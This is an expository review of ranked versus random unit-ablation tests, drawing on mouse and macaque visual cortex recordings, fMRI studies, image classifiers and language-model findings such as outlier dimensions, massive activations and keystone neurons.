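# Ranked and random unit ablation: testing whether a few units carry a network's representation, and reading the similarity curves

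## How the test works and what its curves plot

Brains and artificial neural networks both represent their inputs through the joint activity of many small units, which are nerve cells in a brain and numbers inside a computer program in an artificial network. Whether a representation depends on a few of these units or on many matters in practice. Engineers who build brain-machine interfaces, which turn neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a robot arm, disagree about whether recording thousands of neurons is better than recording about fifty. Engineers who run language models would like to know how much of the computation they could skip.

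Researchers commonly test whether a few units carry a network's representation by silencing some units and measuring how much of the representation survives. In ranked and random ablation, they do this twice, choosing units once by how strongly they respond and once at random, and plot both results against the number of units left. Neuroscientists call the random version a neuron-dropping curve. *How to read neuron-dropping curves?* (Lebedev, 2014) describes dropping neurons at random from a recorded sample until only one remains, while tracking how well the remaining neurons predict something like the position of a hand. Lebedev also plots a ranked version, which adds neurons in order from most to least informative.

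### Units, representations and ablation

A *unit* is one element whose response to an input is a single number. It may be a recorded neuron, whose response could be a firing rate, a neuron in a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), or a single dimension of a longer activation vector. According to Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, a transformer neuron receives a list of numbers from the rest of the network, applies its own weights and a nonlinear function, and outputs one number, its activation. *Response magnitude* is the absolute size of a unit's response, either to one input or averaged over many. The choice of inputs matters because a neuron that tracks "for" loops in computer code will respond somewhat differently to every program that contains one, so Wilam treats a neuron's response as a distribution over inputs that the researcher has chosen.

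The *representation* is the whole set of unit responses. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write it as a table with one row per input and one column per unit, so each cell holds one unit's response to one input. A similarity measure takes two such tables and returns a number. In an ablation test, both tables come from the same network and inputs, but one is recorded with some units silenced. Often the test instead compares something the network computes from the units, such as a layer's output or a predicted word.

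*Ablation* means deliberately silencing units in a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests that the region contributed to the lost behaviour. A silenced unit still has to output something, so the experimenter chooses a *replacement value*. The simplest choice is zero. Other choices are the unit's average response and its response to a different input.

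The test has two forms. A *keep test* retains a chosen set of units, silences the rest and measures how much survives. A *removal test* silences the chosen set, retains the rest and measures how much is lost. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran both on a small language model they had trained on children's stories. When a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to eat stops just before "eat", the intact model gives that word a probability of 0.98. When they kept 11 units and set all others to zero, the probability stayed at 95% of its original value. When they set only those 11 to zero, it fell to 20%.

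The two tests agree there, but they can disagree when two units carry the same information. Either unit looks sufficient in a keep test, because it preserves the information by itself, but dispensable in a removal test, because the other unit still carries it.

### The procedure

The standard keep test, with its random comparison, goes like this:

1. Feed the inputs to the intact network and store the full representation.
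2. Give every unit a score, usually its response magnitude, and sort the units from highest to lowest.
3. Keep the top *k* units and set all the others to the replacement value.
4. Recompute the representation from what remains.
5. Measure how similar the result is to the full representation. This is the *reconstruction similarity*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for larger and larger *k*, and plot similarity against the fraction of units kept. The result is the *ranked curve*.
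7. For each *k*, draw *k* units at random, run steps 4 and 5 on them, repeat with fresh draws and average. The result is the *random curve*, and each draw is a *size-matched random set*.

Researchers vary nearly every step. For example, the score in step 2 can be something other than plain magnitude. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ranked the units of seven language models by how much their response magnitude differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Silencing the top 1% of units lowered the models' accuracy on new sentence pairs by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for a random 1%, with four random draws. These results give one point on each of two removal curves, and the paper adds points at 0.5% and 5%.

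*k* can also vary between inputs. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) rank the units separately for each input and keep those with the largest absolute responses until these add up to a set share of the total across all units. An input that excites a few units strongly then needs fewer units than one that excites many equally. Ranking per input can also keep a unit that responds rarely but strongly, which a fixed set chosen by average response could miss.

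To compare curves, researchers often reduce each one to a single number. The *threshold fraction* is the smallest fraction of units at which a curve reaches a chosen similarity, such as 0.9. Szatkowski and colleagues use the reverse measure, *critical sparsity*, which is the largest fraction of units they can silence while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the important parts of a language model, uses the whole curve instead. It tests ten fractions of the connections between the model's parts, from 0.1% to 100%, and computes the area under the resulting curve, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

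### Eight units, worked by hand

In a simple example, eight units respond to an input with the values 10, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Each unit contributes its response times a fixed vector, and the eight fixed vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The representation is then a vector in eight dimensions whose coordinates are the eight responses. The layers that Korznikov and colleagues study have roughly this form, because each layer's output is a sum of one vector per active unit, but those vectors need not be at right angles or of equal length.

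Cosine similarity can serve as the score. It compares the directions of two vectors by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by both lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The squared responses add up to 100 + 36 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 153, so the full arrow has length √153, about 12.37. Keep the top two units and set the rest to zero, and the new arrow is (10, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with length √136. The products of matching coordinates also add up to 136, because the silenced units contribute nothing. So

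$$\text{similarity} = \frac{136}{\sqrt{136}\,\sqrt{153}} = \sqrt{\frac{136}{153}} \approx 0.94.$$

The fraction under the last root is the *energy share* of the two units, which is the sum of their squared responses divided by the same sum over all units. Here it is exactly 8/9. Wilam uses the same kind of ratio, for the largest 5% of entries in a vector of neuron readings, to measure how concentrated a response is. In this example, the similarity of any set of units is the square root of its energy share.

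There are 28 ways to choose two units out of eight, and they fall into three clumps:

- Seven pairs include the unit that responds with 10. They score between 0.81 and 0.94.
- Six pairs include the 6 but not the 10. They score between 0.49 and 0.54.
- Fifteen pairs include neither. The best of them, the 3 with the 2, scores 0.29, and a pair of 1s scores √(2/153), or 0.11.

The average over all 28 pairs is 0.41, but no single pair scores close to that. The average depends mostly on how often a random pair includes one of the two big units.

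Repeating the same calculation for every set size gives both complete curves. The random column averages over all possible sets, which is feasible with eight units, but researchers have to sample sets when there are thousands of units.

| Units kept | Ranked curve | Random curve (average) | Lowest-scoring set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.253 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 0.414 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.546 | 0.140 |
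| 4 | 0.987 | 0.658 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.757 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranked curve reaches the 0.9 threshold with two of the eight units, while the random curve takes seven. Similarity in this example depends only on squared response, so the ranked set always scores highest among sets of its size. That may well not hold in a real network.

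The table also covers the removal test. Removing the top two units leaves the bottom six, which score 0.333, the lowest of any six-unit set. Removing two units at random leaves six that score 0.845 on average.

### Why the curves must meet, and what lies between them

Both curves in the table end at 1, as does every keep curve that plots similarity to the full representation. When *k* equals the total number of units, the researcher silences nothing, so the "reconstruction" is the full representation and its similarity to itself is 1. This holds for any ranking, including one that puts the weakest units first, so the right-hand end of the plot carries no information about the network.

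Some scores fix the left-hand end as well. Mueller and colleagues compute

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, *C* is the part of the model kept, *N* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. Put *N* in place of *C* and the fraction is 1. Put in ∅ and it is 0. Only the route between those two points depends on which parts the method keeps. The route need not be a steady climb, either: Korznikov and colleagues point out that their keep score can rise above 1 when the silenced units, taken together, were holding the right answer back. Such a curve overshoots and then has to come down to 1.

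When the vertical axis shows decoding accuracy, the curve ends at the full sample's accuracy and can seem to level off there even if more neurons would improve accuracy. Lebedev simulated a sample of 50 neurons and drew random subsets of every size. Near the right-hand end, the scores bunched together and the curve seemed to level off. Any two different subsets of 49 neurons share 48 of them, so their scores could hardly differ. When Lebedev instead drew subsets of up to 50 from a pool of 5,000, the levelling-off disappeared, and accuracy kept improving well past 50 neurons.

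A removal curve has the opposite fixed endpoints. It starts at the intact value and ends at whatever the layer produces with every unit silenced. This endpoint matters when reading the results in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026). Norton trained agents to play the video game Pong and examined a layer of 64 units in each, counting a unit as active if its average response exceeded 0.01. A mask labelled "Keep" silences the inactive units, and a mask labelled "Remove" silences the active ones. In one agent only 5 units were active, and removing them took its score from +14.1 to −21, the level of random play. That drop is informative about those 5 units. In the comparison agents, whose earlier layers had been free to learn, all 64 units were active. "Remove" also sent their scores to −21, but it did so by silencing the entire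 layer, which would be expected to cause a collapse however the layer was organised.

In a typical keep test, the ranked curve rises steeply over the first few units and then flattens, while the random curve climbs more gradually. The gap between them is therefore wide on the left and narrows to zero on the right. In the eight-unit example, it is 0.56 with one unit kept, 0.53 with two, and 0.07 with seven. If all eight units responded equally, there would be no gap, because the similarity would depend only on how many were kept. Any two, for example, would give √(2/8), or 0.5.

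Researchers read a wide gap between the ranked and random curves in three ways. The first reading is that a small set of strongly responding units carries the representation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) adopt it for their recordings from mouse visual cortex in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*. The second gives more weight to how well random sets do on their own, and takes the representation to be spread over many units. For example, in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) delete half the numbers that represent a text and lose little. The third is that networks with quite different internal organisation can get the same similarity scores, so the curves reveal little about how the representation is divided among the units. Much of the evidence for this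 reading comes from *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026).

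## The view that a few strongly responding units carry the representation

People who hold this view take the gap between the ranked and random curves as direct evidence that the strongly responding units carry the representation. Their full claim is that these units are both *sufficient*, meaning they can reproduce the representation without the rest, and *necessary*, meaning the rest can't reproduce it without them. Keeping only the strong units tests sufficiency, and removing them tests necessity. The best recent case for sufficiency comes from mouse visual cortex, and the best case for necessity comes from language models.

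### About 12% of the neurons in mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues used public recordings of about 10,000 neurons at once in each of four mice. The neurons are in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The recordings use two-photon calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects a fluorescent marker that brightens when a neuron fires. The mice saw 2,800 natural images, each at least twice, and the dataset gives every neuron's average response to every image.

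Wang and colleagues first trained two networks together for each mouse, rather than running the ablation directly on these responses. One network turns an image into a 16-by-64 grid of numbers, called a feature map, and the other turns the neural responses to that image into a grid of the same size. Training adjusts both networks so that the map from a set of responses is close to the map of the image that evoked them and far from the maps of the other images in the same batch of 128.

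After training, the neural map can be used to look up the image. Among 280 images that the networks had not trained on, the correct one ranked first 36.8% of the time, compared with 0.36% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between mice, from 22.1% to 59.3%.

The network that reads the neurons works in four steps:

1. Neuron *i* has its own learned list of numbers, an *embedding*. The network multiplies the embedding by the neuron's response: $\mathbf{e}_i = r_i\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\text{emb}}$. Doubling the response doubles the length of the vector.
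2. Self-attention mixes these vectors. It computes three new vectors for each neuron, a query, a key and a value. The match between one neuron's query and another's key sets how much weight the first gives the second. Each neuron's weights add up to 1, and its new vector is the weighted sum of all the values.
3. The network reduces each neuron's new vector to a single number, using another learned list that belongs to that neuron: $u_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{agg}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_i^{\text{atten}}$.
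4. A multilayer perceptron, which is a stack of ordinary network layers, turns the resulting 10,000 or so numbers into the 1,024 numbers of the feature map.

For the keep test, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons by response magnitude and scored each rebuilt map against the full-population map with SSIM. This measure compares two maps patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The most responsive 12.00 ± 2.31% of neurons, about 1,200 per mouse, were enough to reach an SSIM of 0.9. Random sets, averaged over 10 draws at each size, needed a much larger share of the neurons to reach the same score.

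The ± is a standard error over four mice. An error of that size means the lowest and highest mice differ by at least eight percentage points, so 12% is a rough figure. The 0.9 threshold is fairly demanding, because the full-population neural map matches the map of the corresponding image with an average SSIM of only 0.66 to 0.76, depending on the mouse. Keeping only the top 12% of the population therefore changes the neural map less than the full-population map already differs from the image's map.

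Wang and colleagues conclude that the match between images and neural activity is "driven by a small subset of highly responsive neurons" rather than by activity spread uniformly over the population. They also read the self-attention weights as the strengths of functional connections between neurons, and find that most pairs have weak connections while a few have very strong ones. They argue that both results support neuroscientist György Buzsáki's older hypothesis that a small fraction of neurons and connections performs most of the cortex's processing.

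The ablation supports this argument better than the attention weights do. The weights belong to a network that Wang and colleagues trained, so a strong weight between two neurons doesn't show that the neurons influence each other in the mouse.

### Which neurons, and silenced how?

Wang and colleagues don't specify, in the paper or its appendix, whether they ranked the neurons separately for each image or once, by overall response. Only the analysis code could show which they did. If they ranked them once, the same 1,200 neurons are enough for every image, and the other 8,800 add little to any of them. If they ranked them for each image, each image might have its own 1,200, and the mouse might need nearly all of its neurons to cover the whole set.

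Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, showed 200 natural images to mice, most of them under anaesthesia, while imaging several hundred V1 neurons at a time. Only about 2.5% of the neurons responded to any given image. But 85% responded to at least one image, and the groups that responded to two different images shared only about 5% of their neurons.

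Yoshida and Ohki then ranked the neurons by their response to each image and used the top ones to reconstruct it. About 20 neurons gave the best reconstruction, and adding the rest made it worse. (The curve can fall because it plots similarity to the real image, not to the full population's own reconstruction.) For a single image, this is about as good as evidence for the view gets, but the small group of top neurons changes from image to image. In one recording, 655 of 726 neurons responded to at least one of the 200 images, so the groups picked for each image would together make up most of the population.

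It is also unclear whether Wang and colleagues set the excluded neurons' responses to zero or dropped the neurons from the calculation, and the choice matters in this network.

Going by the equations in the paper, a neuron whose response is zero has a zero embedding, and its query, key and value are zero too. Self-attention turns matches into weights by exponentiating them, and $e^0 = 1$, so the other neurons still give the silenced neuron some of their weight. The silenced neuron's own query matches every key equally, so its new vector is the plain average of everyone's values:

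$$\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{atten}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \mathbf{v}_j$$

This average is usually not zero, so a "silenced" neuron still sends a number to the last step, and that number depends on the neurons that remain.

Dropping the neurons avoids this but increases the weight of each neuron that is kept. Suppose all the matches are about equal. With 8,800 neurons set to zero, each of the 1,200 kept neurons gets a weight of 1/10,000, the same as in the full network. With the 8,800 dropped, each gets 1/1,200, more than eight times as much. The same 12% of neurons would then produce two different maps, and probably two different SSIM scores. It is hard to guess which score would be higher, and the difference would affect the random sets as well.

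In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) recorded about 1,000 neurons in each of two awake macaques as they viewed 2,250 natural images. The study ran both a keep test and a removal test. For each, they ranked the responses to each image, set the excluded ones to zero, and trained a decoder to identify the image from the rest. With all responses intact, the decoder was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance.

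Keeping only the strongest 0.5% of responses, five or six neurons per image, still gave accuracies of 28% and 21%, about half of the maximum. Removing only that 0.5% also cut accuracy by about half. Removing the top 5% brought it down to practically zero, so the strong responses are necessary.

However, the strongest responses are not enough for full performance, which Tang and colleagues state also requires the weaker signals. To reach 99% of the full accuracy, the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other. A single threshold fraction quoted from data like these could therefore be 0.5% or 40%, depending on how much performance is required.

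### Language models: from outlier dimensions to keystone neurons

The comparison between large and random units in language models became well known through an engineering problem. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to halve the memory that large models need by storing their numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. But a few dimensions of the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each word or piece of a word, could hold values 20 times larger than those in other dimensions. An 8-bit scale wide enough to include these values was so coarse that it rounded the small ones to zero.

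Dettmers and colleagues called a dimension an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the text positions. Models with up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such dimensions. To test whether these dimensions mattered, the researchers set them to zero and measured *perplexity*, or how uncertain the model is about the next word. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely words.

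Zeroing the outliers raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for zeroing seven random dimensions. Without the outliers, the largest attention weight also fell from about 40% to about 20% on average, while zeroing random dimensions changed it by 0.3% at most.

The contrast is large, but removing seven units meant removing many more than seven values, because each unit is a dimension that runs through every layer and position. A 13-billion-parameter model can have 150,000 outlier values in a single 2,048-token text.

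In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader removal test on 19 openly available models. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix in either the attention layers, which move information between words, or the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. By this definition, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons.

Ji and colleagues rank neurons using four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They record the average magnitude of each neuron's output while the model writes its answers. Within every weight matrix, they select the neurons near the top for each prompt and keep only those selected for all four. They then zero a very small fraction of the ranked neurons, measure the model's performance, and repeat with larger fractions. They use the term *keystone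 neurons* for the set whose removal makes the model's abilities collapse.

In Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this set has 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. The table shows the model's results without these neurons and in several comparisons. MMLU tests general knowledge, Math500 tests mathematics, MGSM tests multilingual word problems, and EvalPlus tests programming. C4 is a collection of web text.

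| Neurons zeroed | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.532 | 11.78 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| 90 random | 0.706 | 0.486 | 0.770 | 0.545 | 11.83 |
| 90 with large weights | 0.676 | 0.295 | 0.645 | 0.443 | 13.60 |
| 14,272 random | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.398 | 0.299 | 19.02 |
| 43,136 random | 0.214 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 142 |
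| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |

The keystone set is defined as one whose removal causes collapse, so the row of zeros partly follows from the definition. The surprising result is that the set contains only 90 neurons. In the random sweep at the bottom of the table, all four benchmarks reach zero only when 144,064 neurons are removed, about 1,600 times as many. Ji and colleagues label that number as 10% of the neurons, although it is 11.6% of the total they state.

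I would be wrong to lean on the 1,600, though, because the model is already useless well before that point.

Removing 43,136 random neurons reduces the scores on two benchmarks to zero and the MMLU score to 0.214, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among its four options. By this comparison, the keystone set is about 480 times smaller than a random set that does comparable damage.

The first of two further controls tests whether the keystone neurons matter simply because they have unusually large weights. Zeroing 90 neurons with large weights hurt Llama, especially in mathematics, but the model kept working. The same control did more harm to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where MMLU fell from 0.757 to 0.452 and Math500 from 0.748 to 0.108. In that model, large weights partly explain the damage from zeroing the keystone neurons.

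To test whether the keystone neurons matter only because they lie in a sensitive part of the network, Ji and colleagues drew random sets of the same size from one type of weight matrix at a time. In Llama, ablating any of these sets changed the MMLU score by at most 0.011. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most damaging set lowered the Math500 score from 0.748 to 0.628, a noticeable drop but far from collapse.

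The keystone set also stays much the same when the prompts change. Ji and colleagues repeated the ranking with five separate groups of prompts. For each pair of resulting sets, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 74% for the least stable model. All five groups draw on the same four benchmarks, with nearly the same instructions, so this shows that the set doesn't depend on the particular question. It is weaker evidence that the set would stay the same for quite different tasks, such as writing a story.

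The size of the set is less stable than its membership. It ranges from 22 neurons in one small Llama model to 11,483 in a large Qwen model. Mixtral-8x7B has 151 keystone neurons before instruction training and 6,400 after it. Ji and colleagues argue that a model acquires most of its keystone neurons in its initial training and that later training "thickens" the set, but Mixtral's increase is about forty-fold, which is more than that word suggests.

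### Some awkward results

A model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked one of the four options would get about a quarter of MMLU questions right, so a model that scores exactly zero must have stopped giving usable answers. The benchmarks therefore measure both whether the model knows the answer and whether it can still produce one in the required form.

This matters most for Qwen3-8B. Without its 126 keystone neurons, the model scores zero on all four benchmarks, just like Llama. But its perplexity on C4 rises only from 15.74 to 19.53, so it still predicts ordinary web text nearly as well as before. Llama's perplexity rises by a larger proportion when it loses 14,272 random neurons, yet Llama still answers half of the MMLU questions correctly.

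One possible explanation is that a perplexity test supplies the correct preceding words at every step, while a benchmark makes the model continue from its own output, so small errors can build up until the answer is incoherent. Whatever the cause, those 126 neurons seem to be necessary for writing out an answer, but that is not enough to conclude that they carry Qwen3-8B's representation of language.

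The random set for Qwen3-8B is also hard to interpret, because ablating it left MMLU, MGSM and EvalPlus almost unchanged but cut Math500 from 0.942 to 0.638. This may have been an unlucky draw. Wilam found that a few random sets do far more damage than the others because they happen to include neurons the model relies on, and Ji and colleagues do not state how many random sets they drew.

But the same thing happens in several other models. The Math500 score falls from 0.946 to 0.580 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 0.816 to 0.586 in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so slight damage anywhere may be enough to disrupt the reasoning. This explanation seems more likely than repeated bad luck. If so, Math500 is a poor measure of how special the keystone neurons are in such models, since the score also drops sharply when ordinary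 neurons are removed.

### Units that are large but constant

A unit can be necessary without carrying any information about the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case in LLaMA2-7B, an earlier Meta model. In a hidden state of about 40,000 numbers, four are far larger than the rest. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These four occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first word and at the first full stop or line break. They are separate from the outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues described.

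Setting these four numbers to zero in a single layer makes the model's perplexity too large to compute and lowers its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting four numbers of median size to zero has no effect. These results appear to strongly support the view.

But Sun and colleagues also replaced the four numbers with their averages over 100 texts, and the model worked as well as before, with an accuracy of 68.94%. The model needs these numbers, but they are nearly the same for any text and so contain almost nothing about it.

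A keep test could easily miss this. From the magnitudes that Sun and colleagues report, the four numbers account for at least 96% of the hidden state's sum of squares. By the arithmetic of the eight-unit example, keeping only those four would give a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the full hidden state, even though they would be useless for telling one text from another.

The mouse result may have a milder form of the same problem. If the feature maps of different images share a lot, a small set of neurons could reproduce the shared part and score well without preserving what distinguishes the images. Looking up images with only the top 12% of neurons would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues report only SSIM for their reduced sets.

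Ji and colleagues tested whether their keystone neurons are constants of this kind, which seemed plausible because the neurons have large average outputs that vary little relative to their size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced each keystone neuron's output with its average over a whole response, and in another run with its value at the first generated word. Both replacements reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero, as zeroing the neurons did. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the precise values these neurons take from word to word.

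This is the strongest point in favour of their interpretation, and it distinguishes the keystone neurons from Sun's massive activations. However, Sun and colleagues set each massive activation to its average at that position in the text, whereas Ji and colleagues used one average per neuron at all positions. If a keystone neuron takes one fixed value at some positions and a different fixed value at others, a single average would be wrong at every position, even though the neuron carries little information about the content.

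Two other experiments show how sensitive the model is to these neurons. In two Qwen2.5 models, scaling the keystone outputs up or down caused steep losses at factors that did little harm when applied to random neurons. When Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron in Llama with a random one from the same weight matrix, benchmark scores again fell to zero, and C4 perplexity rose to about 3,650, compared with 522 after zeroing. A wrong signal does more harm than no signal, so part of the collapse in the substitution test comes from the wrong signal itself.

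Ji and colleagues also trained only the keystone neurons. After 10,000 maths examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.2% on Math500, up from 49.6%, whereas training all its weights on the same examples lowered the score to 31.4%. The keystone weights had barely moved, so the 51.2% may largely reflect how little training changed the model. That explanation fits less well with a separate run on recognising unsafe content, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.8%, against 75.7% with full training. Ji and colleagues do not report results from training an equal number of random neurons, which would be the most helpful comparison.

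### Even smaller sets

Other researchers found smaller critical sets by ranking neurons differently. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, add random noise to a model's input 100 times and rank neurons by how much their output changes on average. They then zero neurons from the top of the list, one after another, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to about 22,000.

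In these experiments, performance changes little as the first neurons are removed and then collapses. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Perplexity stays below 25 when any three of the four are removed, but rises to about 1.6 million when all four are. Because any one of them is enough to keep the model working, testing neurons one at a time would not have revealed them.

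These results support the idea that a few units matter enormously, but they give less support to the idea that response size identifies those units. Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation magnitude in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and zeroing up to 1,000 of the most active neurons raised perplexity only modestly. Ji and colleagues selected neurons by magnitude and caused a collapse with far fewer, but they used smaller models, compared neurons only within the same weight matrix, and required a high rank on all four prompts.

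Researchers have also found small sets of neurons behind individual skills. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes "communities" of neurons: nine for adding the plural *-s*, nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying something from earlier in the text. For each community, the researchers kept every possible subset (up to 512) in turn and measured how much the model's predictions differed from the original ones.

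Testing every subset removes the need to rank neurons within the community, and it can reveal members that matter only in combination. However, the researchers obtained the counts of seven and nine using 100 prompts per community, chosen because the community had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on them. They also kept another group of "always on" neurons active throughout, so the seven or nine neurons never produced the behaviour alone.

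## The view that the representation is spread over many units

Researchers who think that networks spread their representations over many units give less weight to how well the strongest units do alone, because units can duplicate one another's information. They look at how much of the representation remains without those units, and at how well randomly picked units do. If the weaker responses still show what someone is looking at, the strong responses can't be the only ones carrying that information.

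### Brain scans without the strongest responses

In 2001, some researchers held that the brain has separate areas for recognising particular kinds of things, such as faces. In the classic experiment, reported in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people who were looking at faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity and gives one reading for each *voxel*, a block of tissue a few millimetres across. Within a region on the underside of the brain, they studied only the voxels whose responses differed between categories.

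Haxby and colleagues split each person's data into two halves and subtracted each voxel's average response over all the categories, so a voxel that responded equally to everything contributed nothing to the comparison. They then compared the categories in pairs. For example, they checked whether the pattern for chairs in one half was more like the pattern for chairs in the other half than like the pattern for shoes. Across all pairs, this method identified the right category 96% of the time, where chance was 50%.

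For each pair, the researchers then left out every voxel that responded most to either category. This cut the volume of cortex by about a third, from 22.9 to 15.4 cubic centimetres on average, but accuracy fell only to 94%. Because activity in one voxel can blur into the next, they also left out all the neighbouring voxels in a second analysis. This excluded 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%.

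Haxby and colleagues also ran a kind of keep test, using only the voxels that responded most to faces. These voxels filled about 3 cubic centimetres, yet their responses distinguished houses from other categories 99% of the time and were 83% accurate over all categories. They concluded that small responses are an integral part of how the brain represents objects.

The experiment had no random control, but one would add little. Accuracy fell by only two points, so removing a random third of the voxels instead could hardly have reduced it by much less.

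A bigger limitation is that Haxby and colleagues ranked voxels by their preference for one of the two categories, not by the overall size of their responses. When they compared faces with houses, they kept any voxel that responded strongly to everything but slightly more to cats. So the experiment doesn't show that the brain could tell the categories apart without its strongest responses overall. A voxel also averages over a huge number of neurons, and a few very active neurons in each voxel could carry all the information about category. The result is therefore compatible with the sparse responses that Yoshida and Ohki found in mice.

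In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a model network on six categories of pictures from an earlier scanning study, then analysed the activity of its object-encoding layer as if it were a brain scan. Their results agreed with Haxby's, and also with a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that had seemed to contradict Haxby's. If a single network can produce both patterns, neither is enough to show how a network stores its categories.

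### Deleting units from image classifiers

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can silence any unit. The results that made this view popular in machine learning came from image classifiers that are small by today's standards. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) silenced more and more units in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. Some of the networks had learned from correctly labelled images. Others could only memorise, because the researchers had shuffled some or all of the labels. The memorising networks lost accuracy on the training images much sooner.

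The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The five networks that did best on new images withstood random ablation better than the five that did worst. They explain this by saying that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use.

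These are random removal curves with no ranked curve for comparison. A slow decline shows that a network can lose randomly chosen units with little effect, but it might still collapse without a particular few, as Llama did without Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons.

The number of units a network can lose without much harm also depends on how it was trained. *Dropout* is a training method that silences a random fraction of the units at every step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that dropout would lead a memorising network to copy information from one unit into several others, but only into as many as the dropout rate requires. Consistent with this, networks trained on random labels with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout kept nearly all their training accuracy until about that share of the units was ablated, after which accuracy fell quickly.

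The best-known finding from this work concerns specialised units. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's highest average response to any one class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

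If specialised units carried the representation, deleting the most selective ones should do the most damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for a general audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are easier to interpret than other neurons but no more important.

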